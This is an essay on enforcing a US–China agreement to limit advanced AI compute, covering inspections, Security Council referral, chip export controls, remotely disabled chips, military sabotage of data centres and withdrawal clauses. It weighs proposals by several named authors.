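The draft borrows the idea of challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but not its voting rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. That rule would work badly with two members. It might be better to let each power demand a fixed number of inspections a year without the other's consent, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Even with a good voting rule, governments may not request challenge inspections, and no member of the convention ever has.

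In practice, each power would judge the other. The draft lets both run their own verification and requires the agreement's technical staff to share all the information they collect with both. This fits how major powers have behaved in arms control, but it leaves nobody to settle the dispute if the United States sees a violation and China denies it.

Much of the evidence of a violation would probably be ambiguous. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state first ask for an explanation, then investigate one site or company closely, and then demand more intrusive access. In an emergency, it could ask the other side to switch off the suspicious data centres during the investigation. A refusal would not prove a violation, but it would be some evidence of one, since an innocent state would lose only some computing time by agreeing.

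### Referral to the Security Council

Finke assumes that countries won't be able to switch off each other's AI. A violator might then face sanctions or a referral to the Security Council, but these would do little harm to a great power, so its main reason to comply would be its reputation. Reputation matters most if countries still profit from trading with one another after some of them have advanced AI, but Finke is unsure whether they would. A government that expected AI to make it rich and self-sufficient would have less reason to care what its partners thought.

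The Security Council would be little more effective than reputation against China and the United States, the two powers that matter most, because each could veto any measure against itself. Scher and colleagues still list an appeal to the Council among the steps to try before using force. Such an appeal would make most sense against a third country. If China and the United States had given up the most capable AI, both would want to stop anyone else from building it. The Council could then order sanctions that every UN member would have to enforce, unless Britain, France or Russia vetoed them.

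A new inspection agency would not solve the enforcement problem either. The International Atomic Energy Agency depends on the consent of the states it inspects and cannot punish them, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that an AI agency would have the same limits. The snapback procedure used for Iran offers only a partial way around the veto. It restored earlier Security Council sanctions, and there are none on China or the United States to restore. Both countries would have to let the Council adopt automatic penalties against them in advance, and they could still refuse to carry them out.

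### Trade and chip restrictions

Other governments could impose sanctions without the Security Council. Advanced AI chips come from a few companies, most of them in the United States or allied countries, so cutting off a violator's supply would directly slow its AI programme.

Sanctions may be too slow, however. Libya held out for seven years before handing over the Lockerbie suspects, whereas a forbidden training run might take weeks. The United States already denies China the best chips, so it has less left to threaten China with. If the United States broke the agreement, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could stop supplying it, but Taiwan relies on American military support and would be very reluctant to. China could restrict exports of rare earths, metals whose refining it dominates, but that would hurt many industries before it stopped an AI project.

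Supporters of chip restrictions can answer that the restrictions work better as part of a bargain. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers used its chips, it might not need such broad export bans. It could then sell China better chips as long as China complied, and cut off the supply if China cheated. This would give China a continuing reason to keep the agreement, but the threat to stop sales would lose much of its force once China had stockpiled enough chips.

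### Hardware that several states must unlock

Governments could keep some control over chips after delivery. Under offline licensing, a chip slows down or stops unless it regularly receives a new digital licence. Scher and colleagues suggest that new AI chips could need licences from several countries, so that if one country broke the agreement, the others could disable its chips by refusing to renew the licences. Alternatively, the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters, or they could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them.

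Switching off a violator's chips could stop a forbidden project at once, without a military attack. This would help prevent a secret project from producing a decisive lead before punishment takes effect. It would also reduce the advantage of leaving the agreement, because a state that left could not simply keep using its chips.

A government would give up a great deal of sovereignty in return for the power to switch off a rival's AI chips, because the rival could switch off its chips too. If hospitals, banks and armies come to depend on AI, the rival could use that power to threaten the whole country. In a crisis, each side might fear that the other would use its switch first. A hacker might also gain control of a switch. The United States has more computing power than China, so it would have more to lose.

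Baker and colleagues describe a less drastic version. Each country would issue its own licences, using a small, known set of chips whose communications its rival could monitor. The rival could see how many chips were running but could not stop them. This would protect sovereignty much better, but it would only verify compliance, not enforce it. Another safeguard would require several countries to agree before anyone could disable a chip. With only two powers in charge, however, either the accused state must consent to its own punishment or its rival can act alone.

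None of these designs would stop a state that removed the locks or made chips without them. They would hinder cheating most in a country that buys its chips abroad and least in one with its own chip factories.

### Resuming the race or attacking the violator

The simplest response to a violation is to stop complying as well. This needs no court or vote, and a state that expects it may see little point in cheating. The threat works only if the other side can resume the restricted work in time, so each side would want to keep its chips, staff and plans ready. Being ready would also make it easier to break the agreement first, and observers might struggle to tell whether a state was guarding against cheating or preparing to cheat.

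Gan offers the leading country some reassurance. A follower advances partly by copying the leader and has less to copy as it catches up, so a leader that paused would stay ahead for longer than the original gap suggests. But if the parties had stopped because they feared losing control of AI, resuming would bring back the danger the agreement was meant to prevent.

Scher and colleagues go further and would let parties use force. If there is credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement, any party could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, and any action would have to be proportionate. It would also have to state publicly what it was attacking, why, and when it would stop. It could not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or overthrow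 a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.

The obvious danger of enforcing an AI agreement by attacking violators is escalation. The cited precedents were all attacks on countries without nuclear weapons: the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the computer virus that damaged Iran's centrifuges around 2010 and the strikes on Iran in June 2025. An American strike on a Chinese data centre, or the reverse, could start a nuclear war, and a government under attack has little reason to honour a promise not to retaliate. The Security Council would review each strike, but the attacker could veto a finding against itself. The draft's claim of self-defence is also legally doubtful, since the target would not yet be attacking anyone.

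Scher and colleagues reply that states can take such action whatever a treaty contains, and that clear rules would make it more predictable and easier to deter. A government convinced that a rival's project would kill everyone might accept a high risk of war to stop it. The threat is less convincing from a government that only half believes this, and the target might gamble that the government is bluffing. A strike could also end the monitoring it was supposed to support, as happened with Iran's enriched uranium in 2025. Chips and copies of a model would be much easier to hide than uranium.

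Destroying most AI chips in advance would leave more time for other responses, because a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild the factories and data centres. Scher and colleagues decided against this to keep the benefits of existing AI, so their proposal depends more on fast detection and a believable threat.

### How a party could leave

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement of unlimited duration that a party could leave with twelve months' notice under the usual "extraordinary events" clause. Before leaving, the party would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment under the other parties' supervision. After it left, the others could still attack any attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues have found no comparable duties in past treaties.

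This could be a real barrier for a small country that imports its chips. But China or the United States would leave the agreement only because it thought its security required advanced AI, and it would then be very unlikely to disable its own data centres. The other parties would have to accept the refusal or use force against a nuclear power. North Korea's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Scher and colleagues discuss, shows that even a much weaker state can endure years of sanctions.

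Finke recommends only four months' notice of withdrawal, because a country outside the agreement might obtain enough chips to catch up. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so parties that gave notice when the outsider started building could resume in time. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

The same four months' notice would give the remaining parties little protection if the United States or China left, because either already has large data centres and could start a forbidden training run on the day the notice expired. Finke accepts this risk partly because a state that sees no lawful way out is more likely to cheat, especially when governments may quickly change their minds about the dangers of AI.

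Finke would also end the whole agreement after five years. By then, a new organisation would have proposed conditions for raising the compute limit safely, covering loss of control over AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it lapse. A major power that wanted the limit to end could therefore refuse an extension without breaking its word. Companies that expected this could spend the final months buying chips and planning larger models, so the race might restart faster than it had stopped.
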